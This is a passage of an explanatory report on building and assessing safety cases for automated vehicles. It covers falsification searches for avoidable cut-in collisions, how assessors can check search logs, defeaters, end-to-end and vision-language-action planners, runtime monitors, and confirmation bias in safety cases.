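| The scenario ranges cover the ODD | Traffic recordings and a list of ODD conditions | Nobody thought to vary something important | Fresh recordings that played no part in setting the ranges |
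| The search was strong enough | The methods, the budget and the failures found | It would have missed the fault anyway | Planted faults and a different search method |
| The simulator is credible | Comparisons with track measurements | The car passes in simulation but fails on the road | Blind predictions of track results, especially for narrow passes |
| The developer repaired and retested every failure found | The cause of each failure, the repair and the new runs | The repair works only in the known cases, or causes new failures | A full new search on the repaired version |
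| The remaining collision rate is acceptable | Random runs weighted to match traffic | The traffic model is wrong | Estimates under several traffic models, then fleet data |
| Monitoring would reveal a false assumption | A measurement and an alarm level for each assumption | The car's own sensors miss the event | Independent records, such as roadside cameras |

### Support for each claim

The UN cut-in formula is a convenient specification, but it uses a fixed reaction time and assumes that the other car holds its speed. A developer can be stricter by counting a collision as avoidable if any one of several reference drivers would have avoided it. For the collisions that Xiao and colleagues generated, this rule would also count as avoidable the 24% on which their three models disagreed. Some of the added collisions will be ones that few real people would avoid, but a developer looking for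 weaknesses loses little by examining them too.

The developer needs to check the scenario ranges against real traffic. The small search in the earlier example used gaps of 15 to 50 m and closing speeds of 4 to 12 m/s, which leaves out many ordinary cut-ins. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the UN formula requires the car to avoid a collision at any gap above 2.7 m, but the search included no gaps below 15 m. If the developer widened the ranges and 3,000 newly recorded cut-ins all fell inside them, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins fall outside.

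That check works only for measured quantities, such as gap and speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by four things together: the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of them is robust alone. For example, testing ten thousand combinations of gap and speed on a straight, dry road would cover one type of scenario thoroughly but very little of the operating environment.

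To test the search, the developer can put known faults into copies of the planner. If the search finds 20 out of 20, the developer can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of faults of that kind. The simulator also has to reproduce the errors and delays of the perception system and brakes, because the top claim is about the whole vehicle.

The claim about repairs is hard to satisfy. *SafePlanner* repaired four of the 15 causes of failure it found in Apollo, and one of the other 11 led to a group of 20 collisions after cut-ins. A company with these results would have to repair that cause as well, or restrict the ODD so that it cannot arise.

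The developer also needs to test the monitoring system. They can feed it records in which an assumption is false, for example with cut-ins 50% more frequent than assumed, and check whether it alerts anyone. This test will not reveal events that the car never records. If a car fails to detect motorcycles, its records will show no cut-ins by motorcycles, so the developer needs a count from another source.

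If each of the seven claims had a 95% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the probability that all seven were true would be only 70%. But the claims aren't independent, because the same traffic recordings may support both the scenario ranges and the collision rate. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. The 70% is therefore better used as a warning that an argument can be rather unconvincing even when each of its seven claims is fairly convincing.

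The top claim, that the vehicle avoids "every" avoidable collision, is also false if some rate of them remains. A more accurate version would allow exceptions up to a stated limit, such as one in ten million cut-ins, which follows from the earlier illustrative risk allotment. The strict wording is still useful as a target for the search, because a single failure disproves it.

### What one counterexample changes

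Suppose an outside tester finds a new failure. The automated car starts a lane change and abandons it just as another car cuts in 20 m ahead, closing at 12 m/s. The planner normally reacts in 0.35 seconds, but it is still replanning and takes 0.8 seconds. The gap shrinks by 9.6 m before the car brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs another 12 m to match the other car's speed but has only 10.4 m, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 4.4 m/s. The time to collision (TTC) at the cut-in was 1.67 seconds, above the UN threshold of 1.35 seconds, so the car should have avoided the collision.

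Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. If a failure found by search is real, it rebuts the claim that the vehicle avoids every avoidable collision. It also undercuts several of the supporting claims, and the developer has to work out which ones.

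If the search ranges excluded lane changes by the automated car, they were too narrow, and even a perfect search would have missed the failure. Otherwise, the search was too weak. These problems need different remedies, so adding this one scenario to the test set and patching the planner would not be enough.

The failure may also undermine the estimated collision rate. Suppose one cut-in in 50,000 coincides with an abandoned lane change, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. That is two collisions per million cut-ins, or 20 times the limit. A fleet that meets 200,000 cut-ins a day would have one of these collisions every two and a half days. If the developer had based its estimate on 30 million random runs without a collision, those runs should have contained about 60 of them. The runs therefore cannot have represented real traffic, and the developer has to find out what else they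 left out.

The developer would then replay the failure, preferably in a second simulator and on a track, and trace the delay to its cause. It might make the planner handle a cut-in before replanning finishes, or forbid lane changes in dense traffic until a repair is ready. Either change creates a new version of the planner, so the developer needs to search again around the failure and across the full ranges.

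The proposed UN guidance includes a procedure for cases where the authority finds the failure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor would give the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests. If the results agreed, the manufacturer would develop a remedy and provide evidence that it works. If they differed, the two sides would discuss why and agree on next steps. This is a sensible way to establish whether the failure is real, but the authority should also ask why the manufacturer's own search missed it, because the answer affects far more than one scenario.

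For failures that appear after approval, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 explicitly linking monitoring findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without such a link, a company could repair the planner but leave the false claim about its search in the safety case.

Published work rarely records doubts about safety cases, known as defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and frequently found partial safety cases that didn't mention defeaters. Including arguments from its own team's drone project, it collected six safety arguments from ten papers. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard document for describing and managing each doubt. For the abandoned lane change, a card could record the affected claims, the evidence for the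 failure, the person responsible and the condition for closing it. They tried the cards in two case studies from different fields. These show that engineers can use the cards, but not that the resulting systems are safer.

### What an assessor could check

An assessor who receives only a summary, such as "100,000 scenarios, no avoidable collisions", can't judge the quality of the search. With the underlying records, the assessor can check it much better, and most of these checks don't require the planner's source code.

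The assessor should first check which software version was tested, since the developer may want to sell a different version of the planner. The assessor should also see dated versions of the specification. In the small search, the cut-in with a 19 m gap left 1 m between the cars and broke the 2 m rule. If the developer later changed the rule to 0.5 m, that failure would become a pass without any change to the car. There may be a good reason for the new number, but the safety case should give it.

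Random seeds let an assessor repeat a run. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, so the same seed and software should produce the same traffic. The assessor can rerun a few dozen simulations from the developer's log and check that the results match. If the driving software behaves differently from run to run, the assessor should repeat each run and compare how often it fails.

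The log also has to include every search, not only the last. About 1.9% of the scenarios in the small example break the 2 m rule, so 100 random runs have a 15% chance of finding no violation. A developer who tried ten different seeds would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one set of 100 runs with no violations, and could submit only that set. The same selective reporting can happen unintentionally if an engineer restarts a search after every crash and reports only the final run.

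Rejected counterexamples deserve at least as much attention as accepted ones. If a developer dismissed 300 collisions as unavoidable or unrealistic, an assessor could check 30 of them at random, agree every time, and still miss more than 25 wrong dismissals. But if the developer kept the recordings, a program could test all 300 against another reference driver overnight, and people would need to review only those where the verdict changed.

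The most informative check would be an independent search on withheld scenarios. The assessor would choose the ranges and search method without telling the developer, then run the planner through an interface that hides its code. An avoidable collision would disprove the strict top claim, and the assessor could then check the developer's records to see whether its own search had covered that kind of situation. A withheld set is a fair test only once, because the developer will fix whatever problems it reveals. If the search runs in the developer's simulator, that simulator's errors will also affect the results.

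For the wider assessment, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium has published a best practice meant to make assessments structured and repeatable (AVSC, 2025). *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) describes judging each claim partly on its procedural support and partly on whether the company put the procedure into practice. A written rule for sorting rejected collisions would be procedural support, and the log would show whether the engineers followed it.

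Current law requires only part of this. Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case that justifies the test coverage, and because the EU requires simulator runs to be repeatable, manufacturers in practice have to store the seeds. Neither the UN nor the EU requires falsification or a formal specification for every manoeuvre. Planted faults, complete search logs and withheld searches would go beyond the rules, and documenting defeaters is so far a proposal from researchers.

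### No public precedent

No manufacturer appears to have published a complete road-vehicle safety case that relies on falsification, though private ones may exist, and no public approval appears to cite such a search. University of York guidance offers developers safety case patterns and a process for building the argument while developing an autonomous system. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* cites published frameworks from Waymo and the truck developer Aurora. A framework sets out the kinds of claim and evidence a company intends to use, but doesn't include the test results outsiders would need to check the claims.

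Approval under UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest to putting both a formal specification and search results into a safety case, because the regulation's cut-in rule is a formula. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under that regulation in December 2021, so a mathematical definition of an avoidable collision has already been part of an approval. Outsiders do not know whether Mercedes-Benz used an automated search to look for violations of the rule.

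Researchers have published safety cases for individual parts. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) mentions work on Apollo's learned prediction component and on the pedestrian braking system SMIRK. Such cases are useful examples, but no authority had to rely on them to grant an approval.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep their search results secret, because a list of counterexamples reveals how the planner works and could help an injured person's lawyer. They could still publish the specification, the scenario ranges, the number of runs and the number of failures by cause, without releasing the code. Until a company does, each authority has to decide for itself how much weight to give a search that found no failures.

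### When the planner is a neural network

Falsification also works on end-to-end systems, but the tester may be unable to give the planner a list of objects. The simulator must then produce camera images and other sensor data, which slows each run and adds ways for simulation to differ from reality.

An end-to-end network mainly makes failures harder to explain and repair. A developer can still group similar crashes, but may not find one condition to correct. Retraining can remove a failure but also change the network's response to thousands of other scenes. The developer can then make only a weaker, statistical claim to have repaired the failure. For example, after testing 3,000 random variations of the failed scenario without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than one variation in 1,000 still fails. The developer would also have to repeat the tests that the old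 version passed.

Some end-to-end systems produce intermediate results, such as detected vehicles and predicted paths. These help a safety case only if the plan depends on them. To check this, a tester can take a scene in which a vehicle cuts in and delete that vehicle from the intermediate results. If the car brakes exactly as before, the network is getting its information about the vehicle some other way, and the intermediate results do not explain the braking.

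Japan raised these problems in the UN drafting group in October 2026. Its paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, says that end-to-end systems give limited insight into their decisions, and that it is difficult to reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It also mentions benefits, including flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. Japan proposed to identify the main issues first, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments.

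Governments and companies that have since commented broadly agree that Regulation No. 185 can apply to end-to-end systems and that these should not be a special case, according to Japan's status update, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. They also recognise that explainability and root cause analysis are important. Japan wants to start discussing regulatory responses, which could mean amending the regulation or only its guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

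It is reasonable for one regulation to cover both designs, because the people in the other car need the same protection from either. But the same rule may require different evidence. If a company cannot explain why its car braked late, it should have to test more variations of the failure and accept a narrower ODD until the results are convincing. This would not favour either technology, since a company that could not explain its conventional planner would face the same demand.

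Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images with language, so a passenger can give the car instructions. Some can also describe the car's actions in words, but a description may sound convincing without matching the calculation that produced the manoeuvre. If the description gives a merging van as the reason for braking, a tester should rerun the scenario without the van and check whether the car still brakes.

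Yu and colleagues propose two safety case patterns for these systems, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. To find the dangerous instructions, they extend the usual hazard analysis to also cover safe instructions and their expected results. They then build a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives using a camera in the CARLA simulator.

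The analysis in the SimLingo case covers nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. All nine concern the automated car's own actions, so a cut-in by another vehicle would need its own branch. A developer could combine this analysis with a search for dangerous cut-ins by making the passenger's instruction one of the search variables. The same cut-in might be harmless when the passenger says nothing but dangerous just after the passenger has told the car to speed up. The SimLingo case also assumes that other road users behave randomly, which is a weaker test than using an optimiser to find traffic behaviour that causes trouble.

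### Enforcing the rules on board

A developer can also put the specification in the car, where a monitor checks the planner's intended path or the current situation and switches to a simpler fallback if it predicts a violation. This is called a Simplex architecture. The planner can be a large neural network, while the fallback is a small controller that engineers can verify.

In the cut-in after the abandoned lane change, the car would have crashed under the planner alone, but the monitor could continuously calculate the deceleration needed to avoid the other vehicle. This is 3.6 m/s² at first and reaches 5 m/s², the threshold for an imminent collision risk in Regulation No. 157, after 0.47 seconds. If the monitor then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs 12 m of the remaining 14.4 m and avoids the collision by 2.4 m. A brake delay of 0.1 seconds would use half of that margin.

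This makes the safety case easier in one respect, because the developer can argue about a short piece of code instead of a whole network. But the planner, monitor and tests may all share one false assumption. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop, and the monitor's late intervention ends in a collision at 3.8 m/s. The monitor would have had to act within 0.33 seconds. A simulator that also assumed 6 m/s² would show no collision. The braking figure therefore needs independent evidence, such as measurements on wet tracks and a live estimate of grip.

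A monitor that intervenes too readily can also be dangerous. If it braked hard whenever the gap was below the 79 m that RSS required at 30 m/s in the earlier example, it would brake hard after most motorway cut-ins, which drivers behind would not expect. A monitor also cannot react to a vehicle that the perception system has missed unless it has its own sensors.

A runtime monitor enforces only the rules it is given. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. Three monitors that checked only for local dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. One of the three intervened about 50 times per run without improving the car's success rate. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still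 complete its mission detected faults in 59% of runs and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%.

The experiment did not test cut-in rules, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the percentages do not apply to real cars. But a collision monitor in a real car would have the same basic limitation. It would let the car drive past a stopped school bus or into a closed but empty freeway lane, because there is nothing to hit. Engineers would have to add rules for both cases, and the car would have to recognise the bus's signals and the lane closure.

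### Do safety cases invite wishful thinking?

In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" and repeated the review's recommendation to rename safety cases "Risk Cases".

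*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) sets out Haddon-Cave's criticism alongside a more general one from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that people who have to make the case that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which is confirmation bias. After millions of miles without a serious crash, for example, engineers at an automated driving company may treat a worrying simulated cut-in as a fault in the simulator.

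Supporters of safety cases take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other objections, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider this one credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

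Sceptics have asked whether this bias is peculiar to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from it too. The question was fair at the time, but the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have since cast doubt on its premise, because investigators criticised how much of the certification work the regulator had left to Boeing. The crashes suggest that replacing safety cases with conventional certification would not remove the bias.

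*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes countering the bias during development. It considers outside reviewers a good defence, but notes that they usually review the work only periodically and mostly towards the end. It would make the search for defeaters a documented part of the safety case and suggests writing a "countercase", an argument for the opposite of the top claim. For the cut-in branch, a separate team would try to show that the car hits vehicles a careful driver would have avoided. The company should judge that team by the problems it finds, not by whether the product launches on time.

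Falsification suits this role because the optimiser is designed to search for failures. An assessor can replay any collision it finds, which makes the collision harder to dismiss than a colleague's unease. But people still choose the reference driver, set the search ranges, decide when to stop the search and reject collisions as unrealistic. These choices can introduce bias, so the countercase team should be able to change the ranges and restore rejected collisions without the planner team's permission.
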